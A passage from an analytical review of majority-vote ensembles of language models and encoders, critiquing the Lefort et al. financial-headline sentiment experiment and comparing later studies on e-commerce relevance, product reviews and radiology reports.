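| GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| FinBERT | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | – | 0.48 | – | 0.49 | – |
| Random guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

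Before fine-tuning, GPT-4's F-score was only three points higher than the encoders', although GPT-4 is roughly a thousand or more times larger. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the other three models by five or six points each, which put both encoders ahead of GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned. The three fine-tuned models scored within two points of each other.

All of these scores are low. The untuned encoders, at 45% and 46%, were barely more accurate than a program that always answered "positive", which would be right on 42% of the headlines. Such a program would have a far worse F-score, about 0.25, because it would never find a negative or neutral headline. Every model did poorly on the neutral headlines. The models leaned towards "negative" before fine-tuning and got better at recognising positive headlines after it.

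The recall column probably gives accuracy, which the papers do not report directly. *Optimizing Performance* describes its F-score as weighted, which normally means that each label counts in proportion to its frequency. Recall averaged in this way equals accuracy, according to *sklearn.metrics.recall score*, a reference page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. If the recall is weighted too, the fine-tuned models have accuracies of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51.

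### The votes

Lefort and colleagues took a majority vote among different models. They call this "bagging", a term that usually means training many copies of one kind of model on random resamples of the data. One panel contained the three fine-tuned models, and the other contained all seven versions, three fine-tuned and four untuned. They report each panel's scores as changes from fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the best single model.

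| Panel | Change in F-score | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned models | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| All seven versions | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

No change is larger than 0.01, and both panels have slightly lower recall than GPT-3.5 alone. The absolute scores differ a little in *Optimizing Performance*, where the three-model vote has a recall of 0.53, the same as fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and an F-score of 0.51. The vote's accuracy is therefore 0.52 or 0.53, depending on the paper.

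*Optimizing Performance* also tried a panel of only the two fine-tuned encoders, which reached an F-score and recall of 0.52. This is a weak test of majority voting, because two voters who disagree have no majority. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the panel's accuracy is exactly the average of its members' accuracies, however independent they are. The paper's tie rule changes this only when one encoder answers "positive" and the other "negative", in which case the panel outputs "neutral".

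### What independent voters would have scored

To know whether a gain is missing, one needs to know how large it should have been. The paper's theorem cannot provide this number. It defines a model's advantage, a, as its probability of being right minus 1/k, where k is the number of labels. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, for example, has an advantage of about 0.20 with three labels. If the voters are independent and their errors fall evenly on the wrong labels, the theorem holds that the majority converges on the right label as the panel grows, provided that

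(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / √n → ∞

A constant positive advantage meets this condition, and so does one that shrinks slowly from voter to voter. But the theorem describes panels that keep growing, and the panels in this experiment had three and seven members.

The independent-vote benchmark for three voters takes only a few lines to work out. Let each have an accuracy of 0.52, the average of the fine-tuned models, and let errors split evenly, so that each wrong label has a probability of 0.24. Then

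P(at least two right) = 0.52³ + 3 × 0.52² × 0.48 = 0.530

P(three different labels) = 6 × 0.52 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.180

If the panel picks a label at random when all three differ, it is right in a third of those cases, which raises the benchmark to 0.530 + 0.060 = 0.590. Using the three separate accuracies instead of their average gives the same figure to two decimals.

So independent voters should have reached about 0.59, six points above the best member, but the real panel reached 0.52 or 0.53. Most of that expected gain comes from three-way splits, so the tie rule matters. Under the rule in *Optimizing Performance*, a three-way split becomes "neutral", the middle label. If the models are equally accurate on every label, that label is correct in about 26% of such splits instead of 33%, and the expected accuracy of independent voters falls to 0.58.

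Uneven accuracy across the labels could lower it further. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each model answers as follows:

| True label | Answers "positive" | Answers "negative" | Answers "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Negative | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Neutral | 52% | 30% | 18% |

Such a model has an accuracy of 0.52, a precision of 0.53 and an F-score of 0.49, close to the fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa. If three such models err independently given the label, and ties are broken at random, the majority vote reaches an accuracy of only 0.56. The models are wrong on neutral headlines so often that voting lowers accuracy on them. The shortfall in the real experiment would then be three or four points, roughly half of what the simple calculation suggests.

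The seven versions in the panel have an average accuracy of 0.49. Seven independent voters with that accuracy would reach about 0.65 together if their errors were split evenly among the wrong labels and ties were broken at random. The panel's observed accuracy is 0.52 or 0.53. This gap is less surprising because three of the models appear in the panel twice, once before fine-tuning and once after.

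The papers give no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests that the six-point shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The test set is 30% of the headlines, or about 18,400 items. If these were independent, an accuracy of 0.52 would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. They are not independent, because headlines from the same day often share a market move. But even if each day's headlines counted as a single observation, leaving about 1,100 observations, the standard error would be 1.5 points, a quarter of the shortfall. A three-point shortfall would be much weaker evidence of a real difference.

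The comparison is good but indirect evidence that the three fine-tuned models' errors overlap enough to cancel nearly all of the gain that independent voters would have had. Unequal accuracy can't explain the loss, since the models' accuracies are within two points of one another. The size of the error correlation is unknown, because the papers report neither pairwise correlations nor how often all three models are right together.

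Other researchers would struggle to fill this gap from what is public. The paper calls its data set proprietary, and the released sample covers 520 dates out of more than 3,700 daily summaries. The group has published the two fine-tuned encoders but not the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 or the models' answers to individual headlines. Researchers could run the encoders on the sample and correlate their errors, but the encoders may have been trained on some of those headlines, and the test would still leave out the comparison of most interest, between a GPT model and an encoder. The published FinBERT may also differ slightly from the one in the paper. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Finetuned FinBERT on Market-Based Facts* lists gains of 25% in precision and 18% in recall over the original FinBERT, whereas the paper's scores imply 17% and 13%.

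### What the authors concluded

Lefort and colleagues did not measure dependence between the models directly. They inferred it by elimination from four conditions that their version of the jury theorem requires:

1. **Identical distribution.** The models perform alike. The evidence is their confusion matrices, which count how often a model gives each answer for each true label, and which the authors found markedly similar.
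2. **Better than random.** Every model scores well above 0.33.
3. **Uniform errors.** Wrong answers fall evenly on the incorrect labels. The authors again cite the confusion matrices, and add that the models' failures are highly correlated, without giving a figure.
4. **Independence.** One model's answer has no bearing on another's.

They think the experiment confirmed the first three. If all four held, the vote should have improved on its members. It did not, so they conclude that the fourth must be false and that GPT models are not independent of FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa.

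So far the claim concerns the models' errors. *Optimizing Performance* goes only slightly further, suggesting that the models reach their decisions in a similar way whatever their size. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* goes further, arguing that the GPT models are not really different from the encoders because they are not independent of them. It says the GPT models may have much the same capacity to reason as the small models, and that they lack the capacity to reason about complex financial tasks such as this one. Its conclusion drops the "may" and holds that the marginal gain "highlights the lack of reasoning abilities of LLMs" on complex language tasks, with sentiment analysis as the example.

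## Whether a vote that gains nothing shows that the models reason alike

Because the vote did not help, Lefort and colleagues conclude that the models are not independent, and from this that GPT models reason no better than small encoders. The first inference is mostly sound, but the second is not, because models can have correlated errors without sharing any reasoning. This is likely to happen in a test scored on price changes.

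### From a missing gain to dependent errors

The paper's main theorem lists four conditions, including independence, under which a vote beats its members. A corollary says that if independence fails, the vote should not beat its best member. The entire proof is that this is a "straightforward consequence" of the theorem, but the corollary doesn't follow. The four conditions together guarantee a gain, but a panel can still gain when independence fails. In Zhang's beta model, for example, three voters with an accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.4 have a combined accuracy of 0.722.

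In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers of speakers in city council meetings use the same underlying model but present the input differently. Only 24% to 30% of each classifier's errors are unique to it. Yet the majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three.

Lefort and colleagues can make their argument from the theorem, without the corollary. If the four conditions guarantee a gain and no gain appears, at least one condition must be false. This reasoning is valid as long as the theorem is true for a panel of three.

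However, the proof of the theorem has a gap. It numbers the labels from 1 to k, takes k as the correct one, and treats "k is the most common vote" as equivalent to "the average vote is above (k + 1)/2". This would be right if every wrong label always received the same number of votes, but equally likely labels rarely do. If there are three labels and the votes are 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2.33, which is above the threshold of 2. The proof therefore counts the majority as correct, although the most common label is 2 and the correct one is 3. The average exceeds 2 whenever label 3 has more votes than label 1, regardless of how many label 2 has. Three independent voters, each with an accuracy of 0.52, pass the proof's test 62% of the time, but the correct label is the sole winner only 53% of the time.

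The result for large panels is still true, and counting each label separately proves it. Let p be the probability of a vote for the correct label and q the probability of a vote for any particular wrong one. As the panel grows, the labels' vote shares approach these probabilities, so the correct label pulls ahead if p is larger than q. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the risk for n independent voters:

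P(correct label is not the sole winner) ≤ (k − 1) · exp( −n(p − q)² / 2 )

With p = 0.52 and q = 0.24, a hundred voters fail at most 4% of the time.

The panel in the experiment had only three members, so the limit is of little use there. But for three independent voters with three labels, equal accuracies, evenly split errors and random tie-breaking, a direct count gives

gain over one voter = 1.5 · p · (p − 1/3) · (1 − p)

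The expected gain from voting is positive for every accuracy between one third and one, and is seven points at an accuracy of 0.52. The theorem therefore holds in the relevant case, and the vote's failure to improve accuracy shows that one of the theorem's conditions was not met.

It is unclear whether independence was the condition that failed. Lefort and colleagues regard the other three conditions as confirmed, which is too generous. The models' trouble with neutral headlines suggests that their errors were not spread evenly and that the models may have done worse than chance on that label. Lefort and colleagues support the condition of evenly spread errors by noting that the models' failures are highly correlated, but that is evidence about independence. They do not report the correlation itself, which would have tested independence without the theorem. They had every model's answer to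 every test headline, but they leave statistical tests of independence to future research.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a sensible rule for such cases. A deviation is evidence of dependence only if it remains after adjusting for easy questions and unequal accuracies, and exceeds sampling error. Some deviation remains here, since even with the uneven accuracies illustrated earlier, independent voters would have scored about 0.56, and the real vote scored 0.52 or 0.53. The study's weaker claim, that the models' errors are far from independent, is therefore still supported.

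### A flat vote without shared reasoning

Suppose that every model labels the same 28% of headlines correctly. On the other 72%, each model guesses among the three labels, independently of the others. Each model then has an accuracy of

0.28 + 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.52

which is the average of the three fine-tuned models. On the guessed headlines, a vote among guessers is just another guess and is right a third of the time. The vote's accuracy is therefore also 0.52, and it would be 0.52 with a thousand voters.

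Two given models are both right on 0.28 + 0.72 × 1/9 = 36% of the headlines, compared with 0.52² = 27% if their errors were independent. The error correlation is

ρ = (0.36 − 0.2704) / (0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 0.36

The models need not share a method to produce these figures. On the 28%, one model might look for words such as "rises" while another works out what the whole sentence means. The correlation comes entirely from the division of the headlines into two kinds. One model that answered three times, guessing afresh each time on the harder headlines, would produce the same figures. The figures are therefore compatible with both identical and completely unrelated reasoning.

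Voting can still improve accuracy at a correlation of 0.36. It helps on items where each model is uncertain but still better than chance, and the 28/72 example has no such items.

Real models guess less evenly than this. Suppose they all solve the same 24% of the headlines and, on the rest, each independently answers "positive" 55% of the time, "negative" 33% and "neutral" 12%, whatever the true label. If the remaining headlines have the same mix of labels as the whole data set, each model again scores about 0.52. A vote among three of them gains 0.7 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in scores rounded to two decimals.

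### What next-day prices leave to predict

Labels based on price changes could easily produce such a mixture. Some headlines state the price change behind their label, while others require a forecast, and public news is a poor predictor of future prices.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed news about 56 large US companies by the minute of publication. A favourability score for a stock's recent news had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the stock's return relative to the market over the next five days. A simple rule that buys after good earnings headlines and sells short after bad ones earned 0.32% per trade when headlines and prices were matched by calendar date, but lost 0.067% per trade when each trade had to wait for the first market opening after publication. Most of the difference came from headlines published after the close, which date matching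 treats as if traders had seen them earlier. The same headline can therefore predict very well or not at all, depending on which price change is used as the label.

Other studies do find some predictability. *DatedGPT* (2026) used language models trained only on text from before a given date, so they could not have read about the outcome. Across 61,290 daily company headlines, a reading one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return about 0.28 percentage points higher. Figures in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) imply that daily returns in its sample have a standard deviation of about 4.3%. If returns vary as much in both samples, the correlation between reading and return is about 0.07. For normally distributed variables, a correlation of that size gives the right direction about 52% of the time.

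Predicting what can be predicted from the text may also require little understanding of it. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) found that the type of event accounts for most of the short-term predictive power of language-model representations of news. Simple forecasts from the average past return after each type of event did better than those representations. If the same is true of market headlines, a small encoder that recognises the type of event already captures most of the useful information in the text.

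These results may not fully apply to the Lefort data, because they mostly concern individual companies, while the most common tickers in that data are broad indices and funds. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) cites Roll's 1988 finding that market, industry and public news together explain only a small part of individual stock returns. An index might follow the news more closely than a single stock.

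The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term underdetermination for cases in which even all the available evidence does not settle what is true. Adding a better reasoner to the panel would not help in those cases.

Large models can still have an advantage on longer, more complex text. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, tested LLaMA-3, BERT, RoBERTa, FinBERT and others on 190,236 news items from June 2024 to January 2026. The label was whether the stock beat the market over three days, and the models could read the article as well as its headline. LLaMA-3 was the most accurate, and its advantage was concentrated in linguistically complex articles, where the tone of individual words is misleading. The Lefort experiment used headlines that GPT-4 had cut down to one piece of information each. These probably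 contain little misleading language, so the experiment was a weak test of this advantage.

### Same answers, same errors and same reasoning

Showing that two models give the same answers takes only a comparison of their labels. Showing that they make the same errors takes their right-or-wrong records on the same items, with a correction for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use Cohen's kappa for this:

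κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

Two models match on an item when both get it right or both get it wrong, and the expected match rate is the rate that independent errors would produce. In the 28/72 example, two models match on 68% of headlines, compared with an expected 50%, so κ is 0.36. Here κ equals the error correlation because the models are equally accurate.

Geirhos and his co-authors asked whether image-recognition networks and people use the same strategy. They conclude that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy, just as the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always produce the same output by different procedures. Low consistency is therefore more informative than high consistency. In two of their experiments, the networks' errors were barely more consistent with people's than chance would predict, which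 is good evidence of different strategies. The networks' errors were highly consistent with one another, but that alone can't establish that the networks share a strategy.

Besides unequal difficulty and mistakes in the answer key, shared fine-tuning data can make errors overlap. All three fine-tuned models in the Lefort experiment learned from the same headlines and labels. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) notes that BERT variants fine-tuned on the same data often converge on similar solutions and make highly correlated predictions. Something similar may have happened here, since fine-tuning moved all the models away from their earlier lean towards "negative". The group did not test a panel of only the untuned models or one of models fine-tuned on separate parts of the data, either of which would help to show how much of the overlap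 came from training.

Even if the models did reason alike, they could still reason well. Three flawless calculators always agree, so a vote among them gains nothing. If the headlines allow an accuracy of at most 0.52, expert analysts could not score higher, and neither could their majority vote, yet the paper's argument would imply that the experts lack reasoning ability too.

The claim that large models have no advantage rests on the individual scores, and the vote adds no evidence for it. Those scores are a fair reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was worth its extra cost on this task, but they measure reasoning poorly because much of the information that determines the label may be missing from the text. In *FinMarBa*, Lefort and colleagues write that the task should be understood in terms of market perception, not semantics. The abstract of *Optimizing Performance* mentions only "behavioral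 similarities" between the small and large models, which is much closer to what the experiment supports.

There seems to be no published reply to the argument about reasoning. Kohli cites the paper briefly, for the idea that shared training should make models dependent, then recommends panels whose members differ in their underlying reasoning. That may be good advice, but correlated errors alone don't show that reasoning is what needs to differ.

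### Tests that could separate the explanations

The table compares four hypothetical panels of three models, in which every model has an accuracy of 0.52. In the third panel, the models are all right on 42% of headlines, all give the same wrong label on 28%, and all guess independently on the remaining 30%.

| Panel | Vote accuracy | Error correlation | All three agree | Same wrong label when two models are wrong |
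|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.59 | 0 | 17% | 50% |
| 28% solved, 72% guessed | 0.52 | 0.36 | 36% | 50% |
| 42% solved, 28% shared wrong label, 30% guessed | 0.52 | 0.73 | 73% | 84% |
| One model entered three times, with fixed answers | 0.52 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last three panels have the same vote accuracy, so the vote can't tell them apart, but the individual answers can.

When two models both mislabel an item in a three-label task, they would pick the same wrong label half the time by chance, if they choose evenly between the wrong labels. Agreement has to exceed that rate to suggest that their errors are related. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

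If the models favour certain labels, however, the baseline is no longer half. In the uneven version of the guessing example, the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint errors just because they all predict "positive" so often. Researchers should therefore calculate the baseline from the models' confusion matrices, separately for each true label. Price labels complicate the test further, because models that interpret a headline correctly give the same answer, which is marked wrong whenever the market moves the other way.

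People could label the tone of the same headlines without seeing the price changes. If the models agreed much better with these labels and voting began to help, the price labels would probably be the reason voting had gained nothing. If GPT-4 was also more accurate than the encoders, the claim that it reasons no better would lose its main support. The models would need to be fine-tuned again on the human labels, or not fine-tuned at all, because the existing versions have learned to predict prices. The released sample is large enough for a first attempt.

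Neither a model that sees only the headline nor a vote among such models can be more accurate than always picking the most probable label given the headline. In the 28/72 example, this limit would be 0.52 if the labels of the guessed headlines were random and equally likely.

Researchers could estimate the best possible accuracy by collecting pairs of nearly identical headlines from different dates and measuring the share s of pairs whose labels match. If the wording carries all the relevant information and the two labels are otherwise unrelated, the best possible accuracy lies between s and √s. For example, an s of 0.52 would put it between 0.52 and 0.72. That range is wide, but if its upper end were near the models' scores, voting could add little accuracy whether or not the models reason alike.

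A more obvious approach is to test a much stronger model, but that would require recent headlines. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. A high score on headlines from 2010 to 2024 could therefore come from memory.

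Written explanations are a limited test of whether the models reason alike. FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa output only labels, and comparing language models' explanations can mislead. According to *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), written reasoning can leave out factors that decided the answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its explanations were 96% as similar as those for matching answers, although GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answer. Reasoning can also differ when the answers match. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared reasoning in English and another language when both led to the same answer. The least similar reasoning tended to occur on hard questions, where shared wrong answers were also concentrated.

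Similarity in the models' internal activity is also hard to interpret. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal activity of 16 language models on 800 problems, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.90) than on those that most of them solved (0.83), although the reverse was true in mathematics. Similarity was 0.88 in the layers before information about correctness became detectable and only 0.27 in the later ones. The paper concludes that the models process their input in similar ways but do not share a reasoning strategy. However, untrained models with random weights scored 0.86, compared with 0.61 for trained ones, so a high score may reflect little more than a common architecture.

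A more direct test, which also works for encoders, is to edit the headlines. Researchers could reverse a negation, change a larger-than-expected loss to a smaller-than-expected one, or swap the company's name, and record how each model's label changes. If GPT-4 and FinBERT responded to each edit in the same way, including edits that should make no difference, that would be much better evidence of a common method than a vote that gains nothing. If FinBERT's labels depended on the word "loss" while GPT-4's depended on the comparison with expectations, the models would be using different methods, even if their scores on next-day prices were similar.

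## Other tests of language models alongside encoders

Voting produced no measurable gain in the Lefort experiment, but that test scored the models on market prices. Later experiments tested language models and encoders together on shopping searches, news sentences and radiology reports. Most of the votes in these experiments beat the best individual model in the vote, by about two to six points. In the largest experiment, the better of two votes achieved about a fifth of the gain that would have been possible if the models' errors had been independent.

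### Walmart's two panels

Rokon, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce*, trained models to judge how well two entries in Walmart's online shop match. An entry can be a search query, an advertised item or a product type, and the models handle six kinds of pair. For example, they might judge the query "hiking boots" against a particular hiking shoe. They classify each pair as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant.

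The three voters in each panel are Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3-8b, which are language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and ModernBERT, an encoder with 396 million. The group trained all three on the same 1.36 million labelled pairs. It retrained every parameter of the encoder but used LoRA for the language models, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The language models choose a label through an output layer, as an encoder does, instead of generating it as text. If all three voters choose different labels, the panel takes the label with the highest average probability.

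A model that handles six kinds of pair needs some signal of which kind it is judging. In the prefix panel, a phrase at the start of the input names the kind of pair. In the separate-layers panel, the input has no such phrase, and each kind of pair has its own output layer and two extra layers on top of the layers that all six share. The table gives accuracies in percent on 453,511 test items.

| Panel | Gemma | Llama | ModernBERT | Average member | Vote |
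|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 87.14 | 87.88 | 89.26 | 88.09 | 88.04 |
| Separate layers | 88.04 | 88.27 | 88.31 | 88.21 | 89.96 |

The prefix panel's vote is 1.2 points less accurate than ModernBERT alone. The separate-layers vote is 1.65 points more accurate than its best member and 0.70 points more accurate than the prefix version of ModernBERT, the best single model in either panel. The test set is so large that sampling error hardly matters.

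Rokon and colleagues attribute the prefix result to the two weaker language models outvoting the stronger encoder. Unequal accuracy can't fully explain the result, though. Three independent voters with the prefix panel's accuracies would score about 96.7%, and three with the separate-layers panel's accuracies would score 96.8%. The panels' average accuracies are also nearly equal. The difference of almost two points between the panels' majority-vote accuracies must therefore come from how their members' errors overlap.

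A little algebra makes this clearer. Let a₂ be the share of items on which exactly two voters are right and a₁ the share on which exactly one is right. Leaving aside items on which all three labels differ,

vote accuracy − average member's accuracy = (a₂ − a₁) / 3

A majority vote is more accurate than its average member if it outvotes a single wrong model more often than a single right one. Both cases were about equally common in the prefix panel, but in the separate-layers panel a single wrong model was more common by about five percentage points.

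If Gemma and Llama nearly always gave the same answer, the vote would nearly always match it, which could explain the prefix result. The vote's accuracy was 88.04%, close to Llama's 87.88%. The paper doesn't report how often the two language models agree, but it suggests that the separate layers made the members' errors more varied, which fits the algebra.

### How much of the possible gain the vote achieved

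If the members of the separate-layers panel erred independently, at least two of them would be right on 96.2% of the items. Picking at random when all three labels differ would add 0.6 points, assuming that errors split evenly between the wrong labels. This gives an independent-vote benchmark of 96.8%, which is 8.5 points above the best member. The actual vote beat the best member by 1.65 points, or 19% of that 8.5-point gain.

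Some of the shortfall arises because the six kinds of pair differ in difficulty. All three models are right about 96% of the time or more when they match one item with another, but only about 61% of the time when they match a query with a product type. If the models kept their accuracy on each kind of pair and made independent errors within it, their vote would score 95.9%, so the differences in difficulty account for about one of the seven percentage points of the shortfall.

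Llama and ModernBERT disagree on 14.2% of the test items, compared with about 21% if their errors were independent. To convert this into an error correlation, we have to assume how often they choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. If they do so at least half the time, the correlation is roughly 0.3 to 0.45. In the beta model described earlier, three voters with an accuracy of 88.2% and a correlation of 0.4 have a majority-vote accuracy of 90.2%, very close to the real figure.

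The paper also gives a disagreement rate of 16.01% for the separate-layers panel. If this is the share of items on which the three models were not unanimous, all three gave the same wrong label on 4% to 5% of items, compared with about 0.04% for independent voters. These items would make up nearly half of the vote's errors, and no rule for counting the three votes could have corrected them.

### Walmart's labels and models

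People labelled only the pairs of a query and an advertised item, which make up 30% of the test. An algorithm derived the other labels from shared advertisements, product categories and text similarity. In samples of about 5,000 pairs per task, the derived labels matched human ones 82% to 91% of the time. For pairs of items, the prefix version of ModernBERT matches 97.8% of the derived labels, but only 91.3% of those labels match human ones. Some of the model's score therefore reflects how well it learned the algorithm's rules.

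Voting also helped on the human labels, where the separate-layers vote scored 84.64% and its best member scored 82.69%. But a version of Llama that the group trained only to match queries with advertised items scored 87.45%. For that task, training one specialised model worked better than combining three general ones.

The experiment provides little evidence about large language models as most people use them, because its language models were small and had been trained as classifiers for the task. GPT-4, prompted with a few worked examples, reached only 67.2%. Every vote included ModernBERT, and none used only encoders, although the group had trained another encoder, ELECTRA, whose prefix version scored 88.38%. It is therefore unknown whether the vote needed both kinds of model.

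### Errors on French and Japanese reviews

Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) used much stronger language models in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*. In February 2026 they had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the multilingual encoder mDeBERTa label 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. In each language, half the reviews had four or five stars, which counted as positive, and half had one or two, which counted as negative.

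| Model | French accuracy | French errors: positive missed / negative missed | Japanese accuracy | Japanese errors: positive missed / negative missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 92.2% | 20 / 19 | 88.4% | 19 / 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 16 / 2 | 96.0% | 12 / 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.4% | 21 / 2 | 96.0% | 14 / 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 14 / 2 | 96.2% | 11 / 8 |

The encoder had not been trained on reviews. It had been trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, so the researchers used it to score how well "The sentiment is positive" and "The sentiment is negative" followed from each review. Its deficit of 3 to 8 points therefore doesn't show how an encoder fine-tuned on reviews would have compared.

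The language models and the encoder tended to err in different directions. In French, the language models mostly mistook positive reviews for negative ones, often when a satisfied customer mentioned a problem, while the encoder's errors were evenly balanced. In Japanese, the encoder missed twice as many negative reviews as positive ones. Nearly all of the negative reviews it missed expressed criticism indirectly, for instance by praising the design before describing a fault, and the language models classified 82% to 85% of them correctly.

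Rajiv and colleagues also report an "error overlap" of 23.7% to 24.7% between mDeBERTa and each language model. They call this low and conclude that the two kinds of model fail on different reviews. They don't define the measure, but the numbers fit the share of mDeBERTa's errors that the language model also made. mDeBERTa made 97 errors over both languages, and 23 or 24 shared errors would give these percentages. The same counts reproduce the reported agreement rates of 90.6% to 91.4% between mDeBERTa and the language models.

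An overlap of 24% is far above chance. If the errors were independent, each language model would fail on 3.5% to 4.3% of the 97 reviews that mDeBERTa got wrong, the same rate as on other reviews. Each would then share about four errors with mDeBERTa, instead of 23 or 24. The implied error correlation is 0.31 to 0.36.

mDeBERTa also failed on most of the reviews that the language models got wrong (66% of Gemini's errors, 63% of Claude's and 53% of GPT-5.4's). The overlap is a smaller share of mDeBERTa's own errors because it made so many more. Gemini made only 35, so it could have shared at most 36% of mDeBERTa's. Some of the shared errors are probably on reviews whose text doesn't match the star rating.

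### Why an oracle figure is not a vote result

At least one of the four models was right on 98.0% of the reviews in each language. This is the panel's oracle accuracy, an upper limit for any rule that selects one of the models' answers. Gemini, the best single model, reached 96.8% in French and 96.2% in Japanese. The paper presents the difference as a reason to combine the two kinds of model.

Reaching the limit would require knowing which model to trust on each review. Gemini and mDeBERTa disagreed on 86 of the 1,000 reviews. Gemini was right on 74 of these and mDeBERTa on 12. Always following Gemini gets those 12 wrong. Correcting them without adding more errors elsewhere would require a rule that can distinguish them from the 74 without seeing the correct labels. A majority vote uses only the number of models that predicted each label.

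Rajiv and colleagues did not run a vote, but their figures put a limit on what one could have gained. The language models agreed with one another on 98.2% to 98.5% of the reviews. In a panel of Claude, Gemini and mDeBERTa, the encoder would have decided only the 15 to 17 reviews on which Claude and Gemini differed. The panel would have scored about 97.2% over both languages if the encoder had been right on all of these reviews and about 95.5% if it had been wrong on all of them, compared with 96.5% for Gemini alone. If all three language models and mDeBERTa had voted, the encoder could at most have turned a two-to-one majority into a tie.

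### Mixed votes on news sentences and radiology reports

Two smaller experiments did run a vote, and both report gains. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to separate subjective from objective sentences in news articles. It uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. On English development data, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.70, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 with worked examples in the prompt. Llama 70B reached at most 0.75, and Qwen 72B at most 0.73. A vote among these four models and Aya Expanse 32B scored 0.79.

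RoBERTa found only 39% of the subjective sentences, but it was right about 76% of the sentences it labelled subjective. Such a cautious classifier could be a useful check on the prompted models. But in a two-label vote it changes the result only when the four language models split two against two, and the group does not report a vote without it. A different method, which prompted GPT-4o-mini alone to argue for each label and then judge between the arguments, scored 0.77, close to the vote's score.

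The radiology experiment gave encoders a larger share of the votes. In *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up*, Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested models on incidentalomas, abnormalities that a scan reveals by chance. For each of seven body regions, the models had to decide whether a report described no incidentaloma, a harmless one or one that needed follow-up. Four models cast six votes. GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-20b each voted twice, once with and once without a list that matched each lesion to an organ. The two encoders were versions of ModernBERT that the group had fine-tuned on the task, one of them after extra pretraining on medical text.

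The paper's abstract reports a macro-F1 of 0.90 for the vote and 0.79 for the best single model. These figures aren't comparable, because the first averages over all three labels and the second over only the two rarer ones, which are the two kinds of incidentaloma. Over all three labels, the vote scored 0.90 and the best model, GPT-OSS-20b with the organ list, scored 0.85. Over the two incidentaloma labels, the scores were 0.86 and about 0.785. The vote's gain is six or seven points, rather than the eleven that the abstract's figures suggest.

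All of the improvement over that best model must come from items on which the four GPT runs disagreed. When the runs agreed, they outvoted the encoders, whether they were right or wrong. Park and colleagues found twelve lesions that all the GPT runs got right and both encoders got wrong, so the vote is right on those, and five with the opposite result, where the vote is wrong.

The encoders may have helped most by outvoting false positives. Of the 33 errors that GPT-OSS-20b made with the organ list, 26 were incidentalomas that the annotators had not marked. The encoders missed more real cases but produced fewer false positives. The panel resolves ties in favour of the less serious label, so two encoders and one GPT run could overrule the other three runs. The tie rule may therefore explain part of the gain. The test is also small, with 80 reports and 79 positive labels, only 29 of which call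 for follow-up, so a few items can move the score by several points.

### Votes within one kind of model

Neither of these groups reports a vote by its language models alone or its encoders alone, so their results can't show whether mixing the two kinds caused the gain. Separate votes within each kind give an idea of the accuracy a mixed vote would have to beat.

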